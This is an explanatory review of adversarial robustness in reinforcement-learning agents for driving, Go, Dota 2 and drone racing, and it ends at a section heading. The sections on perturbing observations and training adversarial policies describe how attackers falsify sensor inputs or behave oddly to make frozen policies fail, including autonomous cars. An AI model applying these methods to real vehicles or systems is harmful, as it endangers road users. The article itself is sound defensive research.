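# Adversarial Robustness of Driving and Game-Playing Agents Trained by Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning

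## How the agents are trained and how their inputs can be perturbed

Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train neural networks by trial and error in an environment shared by several decision-makers. It has produced Go programs far stronger than any human player, StarCraft II programs of grandmaster rank, and capable drivers in simulation. Adversarial robustness is how well such a program keeps working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, whether by falsifying its sensor readings or by behaving towards it in ways its training did not include. The training method affects robustness because it determines which situations the network practises, and an attacker looks for situations it has not practised.

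### Agents, rewards and shared environments

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or a car's readings of speed and distance. Its policy, here a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The environment then returns a reward, a number the designers use to express how well things are going. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, tends to rise. The return usually gives later rewards slightly less weight, using a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. The observation may omit part of the state, which is the full condition of the environment at that moment. For example, a car may not observe a cyclist behind a parked van.

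Settings in which several agents act at once are usually modeled as partially observable Markov games. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) defines such a game for $N$ agents by a set of states $S$ and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$. A transition function gives the next state from the current state and the actions of all $N$ agents. Each agent has its own reward function $r_i$ and receives a private observation that depends on the state. Agent $i$ draws its action from a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ and is trained to increase its own expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t]$. The definition allows any relationship between the agents' rewards. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is the other's loss, as in Go, and the agents form a team if they all share one reward. Traffic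 fits neither case, since drivers have separate destinations and a crash is bad for everyone in it.

Training is difficult because the next state depends on every agent's actions. For any one agent, the others are part of the environment, and their behaviour changes as they learn, so experience from early in training becomes outdated. Lowe and colleagues also warned of overfitting, which matters more for robustness. In competitive training, an agent can become strong by overfitting to its particular competitors, but the resulting policy is brittle and may fail when they change strategy. To prevent this, they trained several sub-policies for each agent and drew one at random for every episode, so that no agent could specialise against a single opponent.

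### Self-play and team training

In self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, the agent serves as its own opponent. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) presents AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, as a self-play method. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would pick. The program plays both sides of a game this way. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search chose and its estimate towards the actual result, and the improved network plays the next batch of games.

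The opponent is therefore always about as strong as the learner, from the first random games onwards, and the method needs no human games. It has a theoretical attraction as well. In a two-player zero-sum game an optimal policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, however odd, so a run that reached optimal play would leave an attacker nothing to find. Go is far too large for that. A real run delivers a policy that does well against its own recent versions, and a kind of position that neither copy steers towards leaves hardly any trace in the training data. (KataGo, an open-source Go program, turned out to have gaps of this sort.)

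Teams usually learn through centralised training with decentralised execution, which the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) identifies as the dominant coordination model in current work. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a setting in which all agents receive the same team reward, but each receives only its own local observations. Training happens in a simulator, where all information is available, so many designers add a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return from the observations and actions of all agents and sometimes from the full state. The critic's estimates guide updates to each agent's own policy, which takes only that agent's history as input. After training, designers discard the critic and the policies run alone. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*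 (2019), a set of StarCraft II tasks for cooperating teams, also separates the information the learning algorithm may use from the information each unit may use.

Lowe and colleagues explain that the critic helps because taking every agent's actions as input makes the environment stationary again for the critic, however the agents' policies change. But the arrangement has a drawback for robustness, because no component compares the agents' observations with one another or with the true state during operation. Each policy receives information about a teammate's odd behaviour only through its own observations, and every teammate it trained with was working for the same reward.

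### Three ways to disturb an input

The trained agent under attack is the victim, and the attacker normally works against a version whose weights no longer change.

An observation perturbation changes the numbers or pixels that the policy receives without changing the world itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give the example of a car's GPS, where an error in the reading does not move the car. An attacker has to tamper with the data between sensor and network, or spoof the sensor from outside, at every time step that matters. Experiments normally cap the size of the change at an attack budget, $\epsilon$. Attacks differ in how much the attacker must know. The most powerful attacker has white-box access, which means knowing the network's architecture and weights. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017),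 in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used white-box access to lower the scores of agents for four Atari video games. They also lowered the scores, though by less, with perturbations computed on a substitute network trained for the same game.

An attacker who controls another agent needs no access to the victim's hardware or software. The attacker plays against the victim or drives a car on the same road, and everything the victim observes is true. The attack is limited by the normal rules and physics instead of by $\epsilon$. The attacker does not need the victim's weights, but must train a network, called an adversarial policy, over a great many episodes against a frozen copy of the victim. Researchers have used adversarial policies against simulated wrestlers and KataGo. An attacker could run these episodes on a publicly released model or on a game server that does not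 cap the number of matches.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the two routes also leave the defender with different problems. Suppose the attacker's behaviour stays fixed and the victim learns in response. If the attacker changes the actual state, the victim still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a single agent observes the state directly. If the attacker falsifies observations, the victim can no longer observe the true state, and its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which is much harder to solve.

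If agents communicate, an attacker can also alter their messages. In a Markov game, a message is an action that appears in other agents' observations, and Lowe and colleagues trained agents in environments with such a channel. An outsider who changes messages in transit needs access to the link and must get past any authentication. An insider, such as the owner of one car in a fleet, holds valid credentials, so its false reports pass a signature check. Both must know the message format and have some idea of how the receivers react. A budget like $\epsilon$ means little here, because the sender can report a position 50 metres off as easily as one a metre off. Any limit has to come from plausibility checks at the receiving end.

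When there are several agents, the attacker also chooses how many to disturb. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams that controlled robot hands, drone swarms, traffic networks or power-grid voltage. The experiments disturbed either all agents with a budget of 0.1 or a single agent with a budget of 0.2, and they falsified observations in some runs and actions in others. A policy that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent's observations were wrong, which is a reason to distrust any robustness figure reported without the exact disturbance used.

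### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The standard formal model for false observations comes from Huan Zhang and colleagues' *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It starts with an ordinary Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a reward function, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor. It then adds a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations around each state $s$ and an adversary $\nu$ that picks from that set. At each time step, the adversary draws a false state $\hat{s} \in B(s)$ from $\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and the policy draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$. The environment then draws the next state $s'$ from $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and computes the reward, using the true state $s$ for both.

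In most experiments $B(s)$ is a box, $\{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$, so that no single entry differs from its true value by more than $\epsilon$. The policy's score is its return under the most damaging adversary that the box allows:

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t),\; \hat{s}_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \hat{s}_t \in B(s_t).$$

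The minimum covers whole episodes, so an adversary may accept a harmless-looking step now to set up a disaster later.

An agent can be vulnerable to perturbed observations even without a neural network, as a small example by Zhang and colleagues shows. Their agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth +1, past traps worth −1 each, and its policy is an exact table. An adversary that can report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one can send the agent into a trap endlessly. A second policy, which keeps track of earlier observations with an eight-state controller, gets close to the full reward, but the researchers computed it against that one adversary, so it carries no guarantee against a new one. The benefit of memory fits Amato's general point that, under partial observation, a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

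### Computing the perturbation

Suppose a car brakes whenever the score $0.1v - 0.05g + 0.4$ is positive, where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second and $g$ is the gap in metres. At 8 m/s and 20 m, the score is $0.8 - 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.2$, so the car brakes. An attacker who can shift each reading by up to 1.5 lowers the score most by reducing the closing speed, which has a positive weight, to 6.5 and increasing the gap, which has a negative weight, to 21.5. The score becomes $0.65 - 1.075 + 0.4 = -0.025$, a drop of $1.5 \times (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.225$, and the car does not brake.

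This is the gradient-sign attack in miniature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers. The attacker chooses a loss $J$ that is large when the network does badly, computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to the input $x$, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every entry by the full budget:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

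This is the best possible attack on a linear score such as the braking rule, but only an approximation of the best attack on a network, where it takes a single gradient computation. To apply it to policies, Huang and colleagues treated the network's own preferred action as the correct label, so that increasing $J$ pushes the agent away from the action it would otherwise take.

Small perturbations can have a larger effect when a model has more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that shifting each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ can move a linear model's score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. Over thousands of pixels, shifts too small to notice add up to a large change. Random noise of the same size does not accumulate this way, because its expected effect on the score is zero. The difference is clear even with two inputs. If each reading in the braking example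 had an independent error, spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the car would fail to brake in one case out of 144.

However, a wrong action does not always cause a crash. At a steady closing speed of 8 m/s, the undisturbed car starts to brake when the gap falls below 24 metres. Under the constant attack it starts at 19.5 metres, a little over half a second late, and a deceleration of less than 2 m/s² from there still avoids contact. The attack changes the car's decision but barely affects the outcome, so the number of altered actions is a poor measure of danger. The state-adversarial model therefore measures return over an episode.

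Attacks do cause collisions in other simulated cars. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a single driver for a simple highway, with 25 numbers as its observation and five actions such as changing lane or slowing down. Under the gradient-sign attack, its collision rate over 100 episodes rose from 0.03 to 0.50, and in a merging task from 0.01 to 0.69. A filter that averaged three cleaned-up versions of each observation brought the rates back to 0.09 and 0.02. But they computed the attack's gradients on the policy without the filter, so these two low rates do not cover an adaptive attack, one designed against the defended car, which could well cause more collisions.

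Repeated gradient attacks take many small steps instead of one large step. After each step of size $\alpha$ the attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and pulls the result back into the permitted set:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^k))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for that pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure on image classifiers from up to 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Against game agents it can be devastating: in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, it took an agent for the video game Pong from 21, the best possible score, to −21, the worst.

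Both gradient methods attack the current action and ignore its later consequences. Learned attackers take those consequences into account. Zhang and colleagues observe that once the victim is fixed, the victim and environment together form a single Markov decision process for the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the best adversary. In practice, a second network takes the true state and outputs a shift, which a clipping step keeps within $\epsilon$ before the victim acts. Training reinforces the shifts that lower the victim's return. The attacker needs no gradients or weights from the victim, but training it requires many episodes with the victim and access to the victim's reward, and the attack itself requires the true state.

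The researchers compared the methods on simulated walking and running robots, all trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm. At each step, the "action-difference" attack below searches for the false observation that changes the current action the most.

| Robot | Budget $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
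| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | −660 |

The entries are average returns over 50 episodes. Random noise reduces Hopper's return by a third, but Ant's by only about 7 per cent. The learned attack, which can make a robot run in the wrong direction, reduces Ant's return to below zero.

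Attacks have since grown stronger. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested a standard Ant agent under six kinds of disturbance. It scored 5381 undisturbed, 5329 under random noise and −3107 under the worst of the six. They also tried adversarial training, in which the agent learns on attacked observations from the start. Mądry and colleagues formulated this for classifiers as minimising the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. The adversarially trained Ant scored 1648 at worst but only 1709 undisturbed, less than a third of the standard agent's undisturbed score.

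Researchers disagree about whether this loss in performance is unavoidable. In some cases under the 2020 model, no single memoryless policy is best against its own worst adversary in every state. Li, Lv and colleagues use a narrower model, in which no permitted perturbation changes which action is right. In that model, an optimal robust policy exists and is also the ordinary optimal policy. They argue that the loss occurs because training gets stuck at policies that are robust but mediocre. Their argument is fair for most states of most tasks, but it leaves out borderline states, such as that of a car at the distance where braking becomes necessary.

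### What the experiments measure

Studies of games mostly report a win rate, the share of games that one side wins, which means little unless the reader knows the opponent and how much search each side may use. Driving studies report a collision rate. Mohan and colleagues measure it over test episodes, so their figures are not comparable with a rate per kilometre. "Success rate" can mean either the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task or the share in which an attack achieves its aim, so a high rate does not always indicate a robust agent.

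Exploitability is the strictest of the measures. For a policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game it is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*,$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is what that opponent would get if both sides played optimally. Take rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so that $v^* = 0$. A player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two 30 per cent each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 0.4 of the rounds and loses 0.3. In Go nobody can compute the maximum. What an experiment can do is exhibit one opponent, and that opponent's gain is a lower bound: the true exploitability is at least as large. A failed search for such an opponent gives no upper bound at all. Driving has no equally clean number, since drivers' interests are not opposed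 and a hostile driver's payoff is whatever the experimenter decides it is.

An agent's average results can hide a weakness against particular opponents. A rock-paper-scissors player who favours one move scores zero on average against an opponent who picks at random, the same as a perfect player, so no number of these games would reveal the weakness. More generally, if an agent fails in a fraction $f$ of its tests, and one kind of opponent makes up a fraction $p$ of those tests, then its failure rate against that kind is at most $f/p$. If $f$ is 1 per cent and $p$ is 2 per cent, the agent could still fail half the time against that kind of opponent. If $p$ is 1 per cent, it could fail every time. The average sets no limit on the failure rate against opponents who never appeared in the tests. There are very many such opponents after self-play, because the agent's usual opponents are its own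 earlier versions.

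## Why driving fleets and strategic game agents raise concern

Concern about hidden weaknesses in driving fleets and game programs rests on four premises. All the cars in a fleet run the same policy, so they share its faults. The policy takes other people's behaviour as input, so anyone nearby can influence it. Self-play trains agents only on situations that its own players reach, so an outsider who behaves oddly may put an agent in a situation it wasn't trained for. Where agents cooperate, one deceived agent can mislead the rest. If all four premises hold, a person who finds one weakness can exploit it repeatedly without tampering with any hardware. Each premise is partly true, but the evidence for them is uneven, and some hardly apply to the robotaxis now on public roads.

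### One policy in many cars

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day, whether or not the failures are connected, but connected failures cluster. If the cars fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}(0.001)^k(0.999)^{1000-k}\approx 1.1\times 10^{-7},$$

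or about 1 in 9 million. If the cars share the fault completely, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance is 1 in 1,000, and on that day 1,000 cars fail.

Partial sharing is nearly as bad. If a tenth of each car's chance of failure comes from a common cause that stops the whole fleet, and the rest comes from independent faults, ten or more cars fail together on about one day in 10,000. That is still about 900 times as often as in a fleet with only independent faults.

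A shared fault also gives less warning. The independent fleet has at least one failure on 63 per cent of days, which gives engineers a steady supply of cases to study. The fleet with the fully shared fault has a 69 per cent chance of completing its first year without a failure. This limits what a good safety record can prove. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is evidence about average conditions, but weak evidence about a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred.

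However, identical software is not enough to make every car fail at once. Two copies of a policy behave alike only when they receive similar observations, and 1,000 cars on different streets do not. A hostile driver who discovers a confusing manoeuvre can use it on one car after another, but not on the whole fleet at once. For many cars to fail together, something must affect them all at once, such as a storm, an error in a shared map or a bad software update. Shared software also makes repair easier, because one update can remove a fault from every car.

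### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put many Waymo cars in the same unusual situation. Nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights failed at major junctions. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Mijares Torres, Bloomberg, 2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

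Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stalls. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so they cross dark junctions more decisively.

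The event shows that many cars in one fleet can fail alike under the same conditions, although nobody attacked the cars and it is not evidence about multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The cars shared a queue as well as a policy, and the arithmetic above leaves out the queue. Suppose the confirmation service can answer 60 requests a minute and an outage raises demand to 90. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. One car's request delays another's, even if each car would have crossed safely on its own. Waymo did not say how many cars stalled, so the 7,000 successful crossings are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

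### How operators say they train their cars

In a 2025 account, Waymo says it adapts one large model into three "teachers": a driver, a simulator and a critic that grades driving. It then distils each teacher into a smaller "student" model, small enough to run in a car or in very large simulations. The driver learns by reinforcement in the simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions, but Waymo does not describe it as a product of MARL. In a second training loop, the critic flags poor driving on real journeys, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and engineers test the revised driver in simulation before releasing it.

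In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, surrounding vehicles respond when the driver brakes or swerves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replayed recordings are not enough, because recorded cars don't react to the driver. The driver covers billions of miles in simulation, according to Waymo (2026). But reactive traffic can come from a fixed model of how people drive, and Waymo does not say that its simulated road users learn from rewards alongside the driver.

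Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has developed a self-play framework called Artificial Community Intelligence, which places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads (*Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026*, 2026). Shashua, the chief executive, told investors on Mobileye's *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that the company was using it to train its driving policy and could simulate a billion hours overnight. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes the framework as built on MARL. Instead of camera images, the simulator uses the kind of scene description that a perception system produces. To transfer the policy to real cars, Mobileye uses a model of its perception system's errors. Training with typical errors should help the policy handle ordinary noise, but it may not protect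 against an attacker who deliberately causes unusual ones.

Mobileye's self-driving system is meant for Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxis. Mobileye's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) reported in April that these vehicles were being tested in Los Angeles and that the company planned to remove the safety driver towards the end of the year. Its January announcement does not identify which vehicles, if any, already run the policy trained by self-play.

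PlusAI, which develops software for self-driving lorries, uses self-play agents mainly as simulated traffic. In PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated drivers learn by interacting with one another, and the lorry's driving software trains on their merges, cut-ins and near-misses. The software also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving.

No operator has publicly confirmed that a fleet on public roads runs a MARL-trained policy, so for now the concern is about a method that companies are starting to adopt, and about single-agent methods to the extent that they have the same weaknesses.

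These companies also check the learned policy's output before the vehicle acts on it. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that risk a collision. PlusAI's planner proposes several paths, and a layer called Guardrails screens them before the lorry follows one. Such checks can stop a policy error from causing a collision with a vehicle that the sensors have detected. They offer less protection against false sensor readings, because they may test the path against the same false readings. Waymo calls its layer independent, but also writes that its main model generates signals for trajectory validation, so the two may not fail independently.

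### Influence through ordinary behaviour

Any useful driving policy must respond to other people, which lets them influence what it does. A pedestrian can stop a robotaxi by stepping into the road, and should be able to. A policy that couldn't respond to others would be far worse, as experiments with racing drones show. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained some drones alone, with no information about other drones. In simulated races between four copies, all four took the same racing line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 per cent.

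The premise is therefore true but does not by itself establish a danger. An attacker must be able to use this influence to cause a crash, which requires knowing how the policy responds to unusual behaviour. Attackers can practise against a private copy of a published game program, but testing manoeuvres on robotaxis is slow and dangerous, and they would get only a few attempts, all in full view of the cars' cameras. This obstacle would shrink if the attacker obtained the policy or built a good enough imitation to practise against.

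### Self-play and the situations it misses

Early evidence that self-play leaves gaps comes from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each defend a base. In 2017 OpenAI built a program for a one-against-one version and invited players at a public event to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games against it. OpenAI reported that the program could still be confused by situations very different from those it had seen, and that three types of tricks worked. In one, a player repeatedly lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens were following.

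OpenAI Five, the successor for the full team game, had much broader training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of self-play, with 80 per cent of games against the latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. The developers also randomised the heroes and the items the heroes bought, to prepare the program for varied human strategies. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champion team, OG, by two games to none.

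Days later, from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI opened the program to the public. OpenAI (2019) described the event as a test of how exploitable the program was. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. The wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, the rate is 99.0 per cent.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot at least once. A few won two or three games in a row and one won ten, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports reported that the team with ten wins consistently relied on split-pushing, which means attacking separate parts of the map so that the opponents cannot defend them all together. The bot had stopped learning by then, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* noted, so a strategy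 that worked once could keep working.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, found the result encouraging. He told GamesBeat that players had pooled their notes on the program's weaknesses and still nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" common in hand-written game bots. This was a reasonable point, since an easy trick would probably have spread among thousands of motivated teams within four days. But one team caused almost a quarter of the program's losses, which suggests it had a method and wasn't just lucky. The matches were also far less thorough than a search by a trained attacker. The average team played little more than two games, while an adversarial policy trains over a great many. The event also covered only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

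Driving agents trained by self-play show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar situations. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained simulated drivers on thousands of recorded traffic scenes. In 10,000 scenes held back from training, the drivers reached their goals 99.8 per cent of the time, and under 0.8 per cent of runs ended in a collision or off the road. The drivers were only partly robust in scenes unlike those in the training data, but a few minutes of further training brought them close to perfect.

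Designers can add difficult situations to a simulation on purpose. PlusAI, for example, may make 60 per cent of its simulated vehicles attempt a lane change at the same moment. But engineers can add only the difficulties they think of, and KataGo's developers had not thought of the positions in which it later lost.

### When teammates depend on one another

A deceived agent can mislead its teammates only if they use its reports or rely on its behaviour. Waymo lists cameras, lidar, radar and maps as inputs to its driving system, but does not mention messages from other Waymo cars. One deceived robotaxi would therefore have few ways to mislead the others besides how it drives. The maps are a possible exception, because Waymo updates them continuously and a false entry could reach many cars.

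OpenAI Five's heroes relied far more on shared information. Five copies of one network controlled them, and Dota 2 teammates share what they see, so all five copies received nearly identical observations. An attacker who falsified the shared part would have corrupted the input to all five copies at once.

Agents can also come to depend on their partners' behaviour without exchanging any information. Geles and colleagues trained four drones together, each with its own network and able to observe the others. The drones learned complementary racing lines and almost never collided. When the researchers then raced copies of a single network against one another, average race completion, the share of the course flown before a crash, fell to about 60 per cent. The change of partners was enough to cause this drop, without any deception. Experiments on StarCraft II teams have tested the harsher case,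 in which an attacker deceives one member.

### The case for multi-agent training as a safety measure

Despite that result, Geles and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind argue that multi-agent training makes physical machines safer around others. They think the usual mistake is to train a robot alone and treat everyone else as noise. They instead use league play, which is self-play with a wider choice of opponents. The learning drone's opponents came from its own saved versions 75 per cent of the time, with recent versions more likely. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies: four fast, reckless ones trained alone and 16 from groups that had trained together.

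The policy observes its own motion, the next gates, and the relative position and velocity of every other drone. Its reward increases with progress and race position, and decreases if it flies too close to another drone. A collision brings a further penalty and usually ends the episode. The simulator also models the downward air current from each drone's propellers, which can disturb a drone passing below. Training took 200 million steps, or about 27 hours on one graphics card. The researchers then flew the policy on real drones without further adjustment.

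In 64,000 simulated four-drone races against mixed opponents, league play had the highest completion rate of the training methods compared, while ordinary self-play completed about 80 per cent. Both methods completed about 90 per cent when four copies of the same policy raced one another, so the advantage of training in a varied league appeared when opponents were unfamiliar. Drones trained with league play were almost as fast as those trained alone, averaging 4.96 seconds a lap against 4.93. In a separate test with one to eight identical drones per race, the average crash rate was 23.30 per cent for league play and 77.99 per cent for drones trained alone.

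The real races took place on a 75-metre indoor track at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. The human competitor was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone-racing champion.

| Race | League-play drones: average completion | Human pilot: average completion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13 flights) | 100% (10 flights) |
| Four league-play drones | 90.87% (12 flights) | – |
| One drone against the pilot | 100% (5 flights) | 53.33% (5 flights) |
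| Three drones against the pilot | 91.67% (12 flights) | 58.33% (4 flights) |

Schaepper's best practice lap took 5.19 seconds, close to the policy's 5.10, so a lack of skill does not explain his crashes. He usually fell behind early and took growing risks to catch up, whereas the drones kept the same margins whether they led or trailed. Drone and pilot made contact in mid-air only once in the one-against-one races and never in the three-against-one races.

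These results are good evidence that training against varied opponents prevents ordinary collisions. However, the main comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the drones trained alone could not observe their rivals. Ordinary self-play is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is smaller. The human results come from nine races with one pilot, who flew by onboard video while 42 motion-capture cameras gave the drones everyone's position. Performance also fell when more drones raced together than in training, and average completion was 56 per cent with eight on the track.

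More important for adversarial robustness, none of the opponents had trained to make the league-play drone crash. The reckless ones ignored it, so its crash rates do not measure how well it would handle a hostile drone. A direct test would train an adversarial policy against it and penalize the attacker for its own crashes, so that ramming alone would not succeed.

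## Simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers beaten by strange movements

The idea of training an opponent purely to make a self-play agent fail goes back to *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In that paper, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked simulated robots that had learned to wrestle, take penalties and run past a blocker. Some of the robots lost to opponents that did little more than writhe on the ground.

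The researchers chose zero-sum games because optimal play in them cannot be exploited, so a successful attack exposes a flaw in the victim. In driving, even an optimal agent may be exploitable, because a careful driver gives way to a reckless one.

### The games and the attack

The victims were trained networks that OpenAI had published from earlier work. Each game places two robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid wrestlers meet in a round arena, and one wins by staying upright after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. The attacker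 controlled the blocker, the goalkeeper or one of the wrestlers.

OpenAI had trained the victims for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Like OpenAI, they used proximal policy optimisation. They rewarded the attacker for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing. Nothing in the reward encouraged odd behaviour, and the attacker had no access to the victim's weights. They argue that a frozen victim is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

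In their slides on the work, Gleave and colleagues give these win rates, each against one victim:

| Game | Ordinary opponent wins | Adversarial policy wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

The attack therefore clearly succeeded in only two of these three games. In Sumo Humans, its success depended on the victim. One wrestler fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the attacker, but against the other two the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

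### Winning without playing well

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker drops to the ground and contorts itself, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper never stands up either. In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the arena.

To find out why this works, the researchers "masked" the victim by replacing the part of its observation that gives the opponent's position with a constant taken from a typical starting position. They did not change the network or the physics. Masking made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 per cent. But the masked runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker, whereas the unmasked runner had lost 86 per cent. The attacker was the same in both cases, so the runner had been falling because it saw the attacker's body,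 not because the attacker physically stopped it.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, instead hid the runner from the blocker. An ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38 to 1 per cent, but that of a blocker trained by Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56 to 48 per cent. Much of the second blocker's success therefore comes from a routine that works whatever the runner does.

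The explanation fits some games better than others. Guo, Wu and colleagues repeated the masking test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021) and measured the share of games that the victim won or drew. Against Gleave and colleagues' attack, masking raised this share from 48 to 97 per cent in You Shall Not Pass and from 45 to 97 per cent in Kick and Defend, but only from 65 to 68 per cent in Sumo Humans. Masking also deprives a wrestler of useful information, which may hide part of the benefit. Still, the kneeling attacker probably succeeds more because its stance is stable than because it confuses its opponent.

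### Unfamiliar positions are not enough

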